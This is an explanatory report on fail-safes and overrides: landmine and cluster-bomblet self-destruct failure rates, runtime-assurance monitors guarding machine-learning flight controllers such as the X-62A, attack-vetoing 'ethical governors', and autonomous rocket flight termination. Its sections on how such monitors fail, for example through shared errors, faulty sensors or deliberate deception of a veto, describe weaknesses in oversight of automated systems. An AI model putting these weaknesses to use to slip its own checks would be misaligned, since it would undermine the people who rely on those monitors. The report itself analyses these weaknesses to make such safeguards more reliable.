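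The difference matters when a mine's self-destruct device fails and its battery then runs flat, which is a success by the Pentagon office's standard but a failure by Bloomfield's. According to a 1998 Army field manual quoted by GAO, 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct, which would be roughly 1,300 to 3,400 out of 67,000. That rate is compatible with a test that left no live mines, provided the batteries ran out as planned, but it is hard to reconcile with Bloomfield's claim.

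The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* of 2020 put the chance of an American mine being active after its set period at 6 in a million. The 67,000 tests are too few to establish a rate that low. By a common rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 45 in a million. Engineers may have calculated the lower figure from tests of individual parts, but such calculations usually assume that the parts fail independently. Even 45 in a million is far below the protocol's limit of 1,000 in a million, at least under proving-ground conditions.

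Battlefield results were worse. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. At the Pentagon's claimed self-destruct failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 duds should have remained. Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of Kuwait, reported 1,977. The Quaker lobby group FCNL (2021) presents this as a GAO finding that the mines failed 150 times as often as the Pentagon claimed, but GAO described only a substantial inconsistency between the two figures.

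The Department of Defense objected that the contractor had misidentified some of the ordnance. For example, it noted that the contractor had reported 746 duds of one anti-tank mine, the RAAM, although American forces had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve this discrepancy. Even without the RAAMs, however, 1,231 duds remain, about a hundred times the expected number. The Pentagon's project manager for mines had also visited the clearance operation and judged its methods and records thorough and accurate.

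The full count of 1,977 is 1.7 percent of the mines used, slightly below the range in the Army's manual. Nobody had comparable data for Iraq or the other six sectors, so the true share may have been higher. In later Army tests, the RAAM's dud rate was over 7 percent with a short timer and over 10 percent with a long one. These results make the Kuwaiti count credible as a measure of how often self-destruct devices fail, and they discredit the one-in-10,000 claim.

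The count is much weaker evidence about the batteries, because it includes dead mines along with any live ones. The contractor's staff treated all of them as hazardous. They told GAO that mines they believed were Gators, an air-dropped type, had exploded without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and they suspected the desert heat was the cause. If they were right, a flat battery can stop a mine from reacting to a footstep but leave an explosive that something else, such as heat, can set off.

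### The M85 submunition

Submunitions are small bomblets that a shell, rocket or bomb scatters over an area. They give a better measure of failure than the mines in Kuwait because investigators can sometimes work out how many fell in one place. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) studied an Israeli bomblet that many governments then regarded as the most reliable of its kind. It should explode when it hits the ground. As a backup, a slow-burning fuse inside it lights when the bomblet arms in the air and should set it off 15 seconds later.

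In Norwegian tests in 2006, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed to explode, a rate of 1.11 percent. Israel fired the same type into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah that summer. King and colleagues examined places where shells carrying 49 bomblets each had burst. They used the empty shells and other debris to estimate how many shells had opened, then counted the duds. The failure rates at three sites were 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent. They excluded shells that had failed to open properly, which would have raised these rates.

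The three sites account for only eight shells and 392 bomblets. The sample is also biased towards failures, as King and colleagues acknowledge, because clearance teams heard only about places where someone had found duds. Another clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 percent at a different site, although it expected a fuller search to find more duds. These problems make 10 percent a poor estimate for the whole of Lebanon, but they can hardly explain the entire gap with the tests, because eight shells would leave about four duds at the Norwegian rate and these left 42.

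The Norwegian tests provided little evidence about the self-destruct device because it was seldom needed. The bomblets fell on hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always worked. The self-destruct device had to act only 35 times and succeeded 26 times (74 percent). Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11 percent. The low overall failure rate was due mainly to the impact fuze, so it does not show that the self-destruct device is a good override.

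The M85's backup can also fail for the same reasons as the impact fuze. Neither works until the bomblet has armed, so damage that prevents arming disables both. Of the 104 Norwegian duds, 95 had not armed. Both systems also fire the same detonator. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that opened normally had armed fully, so both the impact fuze and the backup had failed. For duds with no visible damage, King and colleagues consider a faulty explosive component the best explanation. If the overall failure rate was near 10 percent, about 5 percent of bomblets became armed duds, compared with 0.1 percent in the tests.

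Unlike the American mines, the M85 has no battery that would disarm it by running down. Its impact fuze is mechanical, so an armed dud can still explode if someone knocks it long afterwards. In April 2007, almost eight months after the war, a buried M85 killed a woman who disturbed it while gardening. The self-destruct device also gives a dud a second way to explode, and clearance teams can't disarm the dud by hand, as they often can with older bomblets. The limits in Amended Protocol II don't apply to the M85 because it isn't a mine.

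The dispute has resumed since Lithuania withdrew from the treaty that bans cluster munitions. Supporters of the weapons argue that newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms reduce the danger to civilians. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says that no new model changes the conclusions of the M85 study. The organisation first published that study and campaigns against these weapons, and field data on newer models would be stronger evidence than either side's assurances. But its argument about scale applies to any model. If only 1 percent of the bomblets that fell on Lebanon in 2006 had failed, about 40,000 duds would have remained.

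### Before the timer runs out

A timer limits how long a weapon endangers people, but until it expires, even a perfectly reliable one does not affect what the weapon attacks. A mine set to self-destruct after 15 days is as dangerous to a child on the third day as it is to a soldier, which is one of FCNL's objections to self-destructing mines.

A shorter setting reduces that danger but may end the mine's protection too early. American scatterable mines begin to destroy themselves at 80 percent of their set time, so a four-hour minefield starts to thin out after 3 hours and 12 minutes. An enemy that arrives in the fifth hour can cross it freely. This false stop results from a commander's guess about how long the fighting would last. About 0.5 percent of the mines also destroy themselves immediately because they fail an electronic self-test as they arm.

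Self-destruction is itself an explosion, and people nearby may not know when to expect it. Bomb disposal teams wait 22 days before dealing with Gator duds, which covers the longest setting of 15 days plus a seven-day margin. A farmer is unlikely to know the setting or even the type of mine.

Civilians may face these risks in more places. An updated version of FCNL's brief reports that a December 2025 Pentagon memo lets American commanders use anti-personnel mines anywhere in the world, whereas earlier policy had confined their use to Korea. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* (2020), also since updated, cites weapons experts who reported in March 2026 that the United States had dropped scatterable anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz, Iran.

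A timer can reduce the chance that a loitering munition attacks the wrong target by limiting how long it searches. Suppose a software fault gives the munition the same small chance of attacking a wrong target in every minute of its search. Cutting the search from 60 minutes to 20 would reduce the risk by about two-thirds. The shorter timer wouldn't help if the munition picked a wrong target in the first minute.

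When the time is up, a safer design cuts power to the fuze before stopping the motor, because stopping the motor alone would drop a live warhead. If the fuze can't fire without power, the munition is less likely to explode even if it crashes out of control, though the wreck would still contain explosive for someone to clear. Software can also keep the munition inside a geographic boundary, but unlike a timer, it needs an accurate position measurement.

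## Can onboard software detect a malfunction and take over?

Onboard software can be more selective than a timer, which stops a weapon on schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong. The software can compare the weapon's position, speed and sensor readings with preset limits and step in only when the weapon is about to exceed one. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor checks a complex controller and switches to a backup before the machine breaks a safety limit.

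Onboard software that takes over control has a good record in aircraft, where it has saved about a dozen F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. Stopping an attack on the wrong target is harder, because no instrument can measure whether a building is a school the way one measures a jet's height above the terrain.

### The monitor, the backup and the switching rule

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common form of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the vehicle in normal conditions. This controller may be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove it is safe. A monitor reads the vehicle's state and the controller's latest command, while a backup controller keeps a simple manoeuvre ready, such as a climb or a turn. A switch sends either the complex controller's command or the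 backup's to the engine and control surfaces.

The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. They therefore define a safe set, which contains only states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. The car left this set well before it was two feet from the wall.

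In words, the rule is to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the vehicle inside its safe set. In symbols, let *x* be the vehicle's current state, *u* the complex controller's command, *b* the backup's command and *S* the safe set. *F*(*x*, *u*) is the state the vehicle would reach one time step later if it obeyed *u*. Then:

if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*, send *u*; otherwise, send *b*

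Under this rule, a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is safe because the monitor has checked it. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup keeps the vehicle in the safe set, because the set contains only states from which the backup can do so. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues note that the monitor therefore gets no harder to verify as the controller grows more complicated, and that engineers can change the controller without verifying the monitor again. They still present runtime assurance as a supplement to confidence in the controller, not a replacement.

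Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight and check that it ends safely. Calculating the set in advance reduces the onboard computer's work but becomes impractical for complicated vehicles. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, though its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

The backup also needs a safe state to put the vehicle in. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop as a car can, so its backup may steer it into a circle that it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything. For a loitering munition, such a circle would be a safe state only until the fuel ran low, so its designers would need a second plan for when that happened.

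F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft from the standards body ASTM, builds on the Simplex architecture and allows for several backups in one aircraft. One might avoid the ground, another might avoid other aircraft, and a third might avoid no-fly zones. When two are needed at once, a system described by Hobbs and colleagues handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it might cross a boundary while climbing away from a hillside. The designers of an armed drone would have to decide beforehand whether crossing that boundary is worse than crashing.

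### How early a drone must turn at a boundary

Suppose a drone is flying at 50 metres a second straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and its backup is a level turn with the wings banked at 45 degrees. The radius of the turn depends on the speed *v*, the bank angle *φ* and gravity *g*:

*r* = *v*² / (*g* × tan *φ*) = 50² / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 255 m

The drone flies a quarter of a circle before it is parallel to the boundary, and in that time it moves one radius closer. If the monitor and the controls take half a second to start the turn, the drone covers another 25 metres first. The monitor therefore has to order the turn at least 280 metres before the boundary:

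50 × 0.5 + 255 = 280 m

The choice of backup changes this distance. Suppose the drone approaches at an angle, 30 degrees to the right of straight on. It needs only about 150 metres if the backup turns right, but about 400 metres if the backup can only turn left, because it must first swing back through the head-on direction. A monitor that can choose between the two turns can let the complex controller fly much closer to the edge. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule for systems with several manoeuvres, which is to wait until only one would still work and then use it.

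All these figures assume still air. With a wind of 10 metres a second behind it, the drone in the first example would need about 370 metres, so a monitor that did not account for the wind would let it drift about 90 metres over the line. The proof that the vehicle never leaves its safe set applies to the engineers' model of the vehicle, and the real one may behave differently. Engineers usually add a buffer to allow for this, but a larger buffer makes the monitor turn back more drones that were in no danger of crossing.

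Some monitors change the controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the aircraft safe, instead of switching to a fixed manoeuvre. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a test of this approach in a simulation of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, flown by a neural network. Once the researchers had tuned its settings, the monitor kept the aircraft within its limits. That dependence on tuning is a reason to test such a monitor in conditions its designers did not tune it for.

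### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, saw the dive and radioed him three times to recover. The instructor's command came in time, but the only person who could carry it out was unconscious. At about the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

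Auto GCAS is runtime assurance with a human as the complex controller. It combines the jet's position and performance with a digital terrain map and continually predicts the path a recovery would take. If that path is about to come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system takes over. It always rolls the wings level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system was built because crashes in which an undamaged aircraft hits the ground accounted for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

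The designers ranked the system's requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". To avoid doing harm, the system must not act if any equipment it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the jet is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. To avoid interfering, it must not interrupt landings. These rules leave the pilot unprotected in some situations, which the designers accepted in order to avoid false activations.

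During development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb when no collision was imminent, would probably lead pilots to disable the system. One false activation could then leave the system off when it was needed on many later flights.

To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. With less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system's intervention would not be a nuisance. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a description of the first rescue, from a steep strafing attack in 2014, as coming "at the very last possible second". A jet at 400 knots covers about 300 metres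 in 1.5 seconds, and few human supervisors could make any decision in that time.

The pilot can overrule the system by interrupting a recovery, starting one himself, or turning the system off. He can also choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection but causes fewer unwanted interventions. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system.

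The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the latest count at a conference, saying that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company has an interest in the number, but the US Air Force has published similar ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions.

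Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures. Counts of rescues and fly-ups show that the system works when it activates, but they don't include the times it should have activated and didn't. To find those cases, investigators would need to examine every ground collision by an equipped jet and establish whether the system was on.

### When the monitor's own sensor fails

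An automatic override can cause a crash if it acts on a false reading. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Dedicated hardware and software tests therefore check the equipment the system relies on. For example, a monitor can check that each component is still sending regular signals and that its readings fall within a plausible range.

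Boeing's MCAS, a flight-control program on the 737 MAX airliner, lacked an adequate check of this kind. MCAS automatically lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, but it relied on only one such sensor at a time. On two flights that sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, although their crews had switches that cut power to the motor MCAS used.

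A runtime-assurance monitor that relied on one sensor would have the same weakness as MCAS, although MCAS was not strictly such a monitor. With a second sensor, the MCAS software could have detected a disagreement but not which reading was wrong. A third would have allowed it to use the majority reading, but this would fail if one cause, such as ice, produced the same error in two sensors.

A monitor also needs a rule for when its own inputs fail. Auto GCAS stops intervening, which makes sense because an alert pilot is usually on board. If the monitor on an unmanned weapon did the same, the weapon would keep flying unprotected. Its designers may prefer a monitor that ends the mission as soon as the weapon's position data become unreliable, and accept losing some working weapons to faulty sensors.

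### Machine-learning pilots in the X-62A

The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA have used machine-learning software to fly the real X-62A. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the software was trained to dogfight through billions of simulations and then flew against human-piloted F-16s, often within 2,000 feet.

The aircraft already had a monitor, which The Air Current describes as a system of "safety trips" that checks more than 200 limits to keep the jet within a safe range. Engineers had proven it in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the jet to run machine-learning software in 2022. This follows the logic of runtime assurance, in which an old and well-understood monitor can guard a controller that is new and changes often. The dogfighting software changed often. Breaking Defense (2024)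 reports that the team sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day, and Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that engineers could load new versions from laptops beside the aircraft or after take-off.

Before the live flights, the team also gave the learned software rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. In early simulations it had regularly beaten human pilots without these rules, but in a real jet it might have tried manoeuvres that would break the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory notes that in earlier flights of the same jet, the software stayed within real airspace boundaries while manoeuvring.

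Safety pilots never had to intervene in the reported flights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with two pilots on board who never took over. Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 took place before the dogfights, so the total may be higher. The pilots could disengage the software independently, but Edwards Air Force Base confirms that they never used the safety switch during the dogfights. In May 2024, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall flew in the jet, and FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

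By the same 3/*n* rule of thumb as for the mine tests, 21 flights without a human intervention show with 95 percent confidence only that pilots would have to intervene on fewer than about one flight in seven. The 200 automatic limits may also have tripped on some of those flights. If a safety trip disengaged the software before the pilots had reason to act, the flight could still count as one where nobody used the switch.

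Test conditions made the pilots' task easier too. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the precautions for a related flight test, in which a neural network flies one aircraft close to another. Engineers plan and simulate every scenario beforehand. They leave enough space for a safety pilot to recover if the automatic collision avoidance fails, and the pilots end the test if anything unforeseen happens. Weapons in combat routinely meet unforeseen conditions, and they usually have nobody on board.

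### Software that vetoes an attack

The limits on the X-62A protect the aircraft and those around it. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a layered design for drones, with separate monitors for stability, guidance, the planned route and task assignment. A monitor that vetoes attacks would belong near the top of this structure. Its backup action would be simple, since in most cases it would be to hold fire.

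Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues proposed such a monitor in 2009 and called it an ethical governor. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and the commander's orders, and blocks any that breaks them unless an authorized person overrules it. Musandu (2014) notes that Arkin published part of the source code. This is evidence that programmers can turn some of the rules into software, but the software still depends on a sensor to identify civilians.

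Musandu mainly objects that the governor is a bottleneck that slows the weapon down, because it can only block attacks that other software has generated. He also worries that a fixed list of rules will not fit the variety of real situations, so the governor may block many lawful attacks. The second objection is stronger. A computer can check a list of rules in a small fraction of a second, and sending every firing command through one point makes a veto hard to bypass. But if the governor regularly blocks lawful attacks, commanders may turn it off, as F-16 pilots would have done with a system that pulled up for no reason.

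He proposes a "codified key" instead. Each time the weapon senses a target, its software compiles a record that includes the target's position, behaviour and markings, whether it appears hostile, and the time. This record acts as a key to the weapon, and 14 rules determine what the key unlocks. Several of the rules are overrides:

- The "forbidden" rule prevents an attack that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement.
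- The "mistaken-abort" rule ends an attack already under way. In Musandu's example, a missile flying towards a man planting a bomb finds that he is a toddler playing marbles, and aborts.
- The "impossible-abort" rule, which concerns faults, prevents an attack when part of the key contains an error, such as one caused by a broken sensor.

Other rules make the weapon attack, for example when it detects hostile action or identifies a target as an enemy from its behaviour. A fault in the key could therefore start an attack as well as prevent one. Musandu acknowledges this risk and warns of "induced attacks", in which tampering or deception makes the switch release a weapon.

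Musandu did not code, build or test the proposed system, and its rules appear to conflict. If a weapon can no longer move, one rule disarms it and another destroys it. When two rules apply at once, the system cancels both actions and waits for a new key, but a weapon that is still stuck would produce another key with the same conflict. It might remain armed indefinitely. A simple simulation would probably have exposed the problem.

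Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a narrower veto, meant only to stop a weapon from attacking protected targets. The weapon could still attack anything else its operators chose, so the software would not have to judge whether each attack was lawful. It might only have to recognise a few signs of protection, such as a red cross on a roof. That is an easier task, and engineers could measure how often the software succeeds. But the veto would miss a hospital with no visible sign, and an enemy could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks to prevent attacks on them.

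### Whether the monitor shares the weapon's mistake

The safety guarantee behind runtime assurance assumes that the monitor has accurate data on the vehicle's state. For an F-16 approaching a mountain, instruments supply the jet's position and a map supplies the terrain, both independent of what the pilot believes. A monitor that vetoes attacks also needs accurate data on what the target is. If that data comes from the software that chose the target, the monitor will approve a mistaken attack because the data contains the same mistake. Checks on speed, position and sensor health will not reveal it either.

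A second recognition program can help only with errors that it does not share. Suppose the weapon misidentifies one target in 1,000, and a second program catches 95 percent of those errors. An error would then go undetected for one target in 20,000. But if half the errors come from something that misleads both programs, such as a gap in the photographs used to train them, the second program will miss all of those. Even if it catches 95 percent of the rest, an error would go undetected for about one target in 1,900, which is roughly ten times as often.

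The monitor is less likely to repeat the weapon's errors if it uses different evidence. If the weapon chooses targets from camera images, the monitor could use radar or heat, or check for a friendly aircraft's coded reply. A heat sensor may, for example, expose a decoy that looks like a tank but is not as warm. However, each additional sensor can fail too, as the *Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment did.

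Maps can give the monitor another source of independent information. Commanders can load the weapon with the locations of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and the monitor can block any attack that would land near one. A monitor can check where a target is much more reliably than what it is. This check would have stopped the missile in Horowitz's example from attacking a radar on a school roof, provided that the school was on the map and the missile knew its own position. It would not protect a school bus, because a map of fixed sites doesn't track moving vehicles.

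Engineers can also monitor the recognition software directly. One method compares each new image with the training images and trips when it differs too much from them. Another looks for inconsistencies, such as an object that the software labels a tank in one frame and a lorry in the next. These methods may catch errors like the ones Scharre cites, because static looks little like a photograph of an animal. They do not help when the software identifies the object correctly but the attack is still wrong, as with the radar on the school.

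War also produces many unfamiliar images. Smoke, damaged buildings and improvised armour may all differ from the training photographs, so a sensitive monitor would trip often in heavy fighting. Hobbs and colleagues consider false alarms more acceptable in lifts, where the doors can reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction because passengers can nearly always take the stairs. A similarly sensitive monitor could be acceptable on a loitering munition with fuel for another pass, but not on a ship's gun facing an incoming missile.

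## What happened when rocket ranges moved the destruct decision from a person to a computer?

Rockets and test missiles are the closest comparison for weapon overrides, because both people and computers have decided whether to end their flights. Most large rockets launched from American ranges carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight if the rocket becomes dangerous. For decades, a safety officer on the ground operated it by radio. Since 2017, a growing number of rockets have carried a computer that makes the decision instead.

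The computer decides faster than a person and needs much less equipment on the ground. But a faster decision would not have helped in three well-documented failures of destruct systems. In one, safety staff lost sight of a healthy rocket. In another, nobody destroyed a stray rocket. In the third, a rocket stayed in one piece after its explosives had fired.

### From tracking to destruction

In the older arrangement, safety staff draw limit lines on a map before launch to keep debris away from people. During flight, ground software uses radar and the rocket's own radio signals to locate the rocket and calculate its impact point, where it would land if its engines stopped at that moment. If the impact point is about to cross a line, the officer sends a coded radio command. A receiver on the rocket passes the command to a safe-and-arm device, which guards against accidental firing, and explosive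 charges then cut open the propellant tanks or the motor casing.

The autonomous version does the same work on board. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (2019) describes a unit weighing less than three pounds that gets the rocket's position from GPS and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The unit ends the flight if the rocket breaks a rule that engineers wrote beforehand. Safety no longer depends on ground radar, a command transmitter or the officer's reaction. The rocket still sends data to the ground, but mainly so that people can follow the flight and investigate afterwards.

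Brian Hall, a NASA official, told the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan that an officer typically takes three to five seconds to make the destruct decision, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. The loss of a Titan IV rocket in 1998 fits his estimate for officers. A short circuit disabled its guidance computer about 40 seconds after lift-off, and the range triggered the destruct system by hand at 45 seconds.

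The officer's decision time also affects where the range can draw its destruct lines. If a rocket's predicted impact point is moving at two kilometres a second, it travels eight kilometres during a four-second decision. The officer's line therefore has to be about eight kilometres further from the people it protects than the computer's. When the computer decides, a rocket can stray further before it has to be destroyed, so the range loses fewer rockets that would not have endangered anyone.

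When a computer makes the destruct decision, its rules have to be complete before launch. In 2011 an unarmed Minuteman missile took off from Vandenberg in California and headed east over land instead of west over the Pacific. Burton Catledge, then a commander at the base, told O'Callaghan that two sources of guidance data disagreed about its direction. Officials destroyed it, and nobody was hurt. A computer could have made the same choice only if someone had already written a rule for conflicting data.

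People therefore still do much of the work, but mostly before lift-off. NASA's list of their remaining jobs includes checking that the unit has the right rules, the range is clear and the weather is acceptable.

### Showing that a system works 999 times in 1,000

The American ranges share one standard for this equipment, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319. It covers both radio-commanded and autonomous systems. The Swedish launch site Esrange follows it with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

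RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need so many successes in a row that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing them. If *n* is the number of tests:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A single failure would raise the total to about 4,700. Each complete test would use up a set of explosives, and a fully realistic one would also use up a rocket.

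The standard instead treats the requirement as met if the builder follows its design rules, tests the components and checks the whole system before flight. Engineers test sample parts under harsher conditions than they expect in flight, and screen the parts that will fly for manufacturing defects. An older federal launch rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), also required a statistically valid reliability model that accounted for storage, transport and handling. The figure of 0.999 is thus a prediction, and malfunctions in flight are too rare to check it closely.

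Redundancy makes the prediction more plausible. If either of two separate sets of equipment can end the flight, and the two fail independently, each could fail about 3.2 percent of the time, because 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. Showing that one set is this reliable takes only 94 tests without a failure. RCC 319 calls for separate batteries and cables, and for mounting the two sets far apart and in different orientations, so that one shock or fire is less likely to disable both. These measures do not help if someone gives both sets the same wrong setting.

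The standard is stricter about failures to terminate a flight than about mistaken terminations. No single fault may prevent the system from working, but one may set it off by mistake if this creates no unacceptable danger to people and the rocket's operator formally accepts the risk of losing the mission. The software for uncrewed rockets reflects the same priority. According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), many unrecoverable errors in these systems can lead to destruction without a second fault.

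Crewed rockets need more protection against false stops, as does the F-16 with its automatic pull-up. NASA says that no single fault may destroy a crewed rocket, and that designers must consider a delay that gives the crew time to escape and a way for a person to overrule the computer.

### A healthy rocket lost and a stray one left to fly

Rocket Lab lost its first Electron rocket on 25 May 2017 when safety officials ended its flight, although it was on course and working properly. Four minutes after lift-off from New Zealand, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, a contractor's ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket, and the officials followed their standard procedure and ended the flight, according to the company's statement in NASA Watch's *Rocket Lab Completes Post-Flight Analysis*. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the contractor had wrongly configured the equipment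 that turned radio signals into data for the officials. The company's chief executive, Peter Beck, blamed "an incorrect tick box", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

The detection step failed, and the rest of the override worked. People gave the order, but their procedure left them little to judge, and a ground computer with the same data and time limit would also have ended the flight. The procedure was reasonable, because officials who can't track a rocket can't tell whether it is heading for a town, and this one had nobody on board. Rocket Lab's own receivers had data showing that the flight was normal, so the officials needed a second source of data more than a faster decision. An onboard computer avoids this fault because it doesn't depend on a ground station.

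In January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket on flight VA241 flew off course from French Guiana, and nobody destroyed it. Its inertial sensors were aligned to the usual 90 degrees instead of the 70 degrees this mission required. Arianespace (2018), which operated the rocket, said the error shifted its path 20 degrees to the south from the first seconds. SpaceNews reports that the alarm came only nine and a half minutes into the flight, when the rocket left the view of the ground station monitoring its intended path.

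Accounts differ on how much danger this caused. O'Callaghan writes that the rocket passed over the town of Kourou. The French government denied this in a parliamentary answer published by the Assemblée nationale. Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) says that it passed close to the town and that nobody tried to destroy it. Both satellites reached orbit in the wrong plane and had to use extra fuel to correct it.

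Detection is the most likely point of failure here too, because the alarm came so late. The rocket was following its instructions, so its own navigation data would have looked normal. Both sets of inertial sensors received the wrong value, according to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), so having two did not help. An autonomous system that relied on those sensors would have made the same mistake. GPS would have shown the true path, but the computer would also have needed correct limit lines, which come from the same kind of pre-launch preparation in which the wrong value went unnoticed.

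If someone had noticed the error in the first minutes, destroying the rocket might have dropped debris on the town. Letting it fly turned out well. A similar choice ended badly in China in 1996, when a Long March 3B veered off course just after lift-off. The retired US Air Force officer Wayne Eleazer told O'Callaghan that the Chinese chose not to destroy it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The rocket crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. If Eleazer's account is right, the failure was in the decision, and a computer would have done better only if its rules had put the village ahead of the buildings.

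### Starship's forty-second delay

The first full Starship rocket, which SpaceX launched from Texas in April 2023, had an autonomous destruct system. When the rocket lost control and began to tumble, the computer issued the destruct command, and SpaceX said all the detonators fired as expected. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds later. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said it "took way too long to rupture the tanks" and that the system needed a much longer explosive cord. He thought thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped to tear the rocket apart.

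The last step had failed, and the delay was roughly ten times the three to five seconds that automation saves. A human officer would have faced the same delay, because the officer's command would have fired the same charges. Testing each component separately would not have revealed the problem, since the computer and detonators worked. RCC 319 therefore also calls for an analysis of how the vehicle will break up.

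The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico. If the rocket had gone astray just after lift-off, it could have reached spectators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, included the termination system among 63 corrective actions that SpaceX had to complete before flying again. SpaceX fitted a new system to the second Starship. In 2026, on Starship's fourteenth flight, the autonomous system destroyed the booster after it abandoned a landing attempt.

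### Adoption since 2017

The first launch to rely on an autonomous system was a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 19 February 2017. General Jay Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, said the system would save time and money by requiring fewer radars and less telemetry, the data a rocket radios to the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Wayne Monteith, who oversaw the launch for the Air Force, told O'Callaghan that the launch was "very tense", although he had studied the data and was confident in the system.

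Rocket Lab introduced its system more gradually. By mid-2019, NASA reports, autonomous units had flown on four Electron launches in shadow mode, where the computer made decisions but could not carry them out. Rocket Lab planned one more such flight and gave the computer control that December. The method also suits weapons, because engineers can compare the machine's choices with a person's at little risk. But a normal flight tests only whether the computer would wrongly destroy a working rocket. Testing whether it catches a malfunction requires a rocket that malfunctions, or a good simulation of one.

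The technology has since spread to several manufacturers. NASA had passed its design to 36 American companies and federal agencies by 2019, and it reported in a 2024 bulletin that several launch vehicles used or planned to use the one system the US Space Force had approved. Sharing software means that each company doesn't have to write its own, but any flaw is repeated in every copy, as with identical weapons. The 2025 edition of RCC 319 added requirements for the telemetry that autonomous systems provide. An FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives companies a way to show that some termination systems comply, but it doesn't cover the software inside autonomous units.

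Autonomous termination affected launch rates most visibly by reducing preparation. Catledge, who now runs a company that serves spaceports, said setting up the ground equipment for a different rocket often took 72 hours. He thought SpaceX would find it very difficult to launch once or twice a week without autonomous termination. The system also opened routes that ground stations cover poorly, such as the one south from Cape Canaveral. These judgements come from people involved in the change, and reusable boosters were also raising SpaceX's launch rate, so the judgements don't show how much of the increase came from automation.

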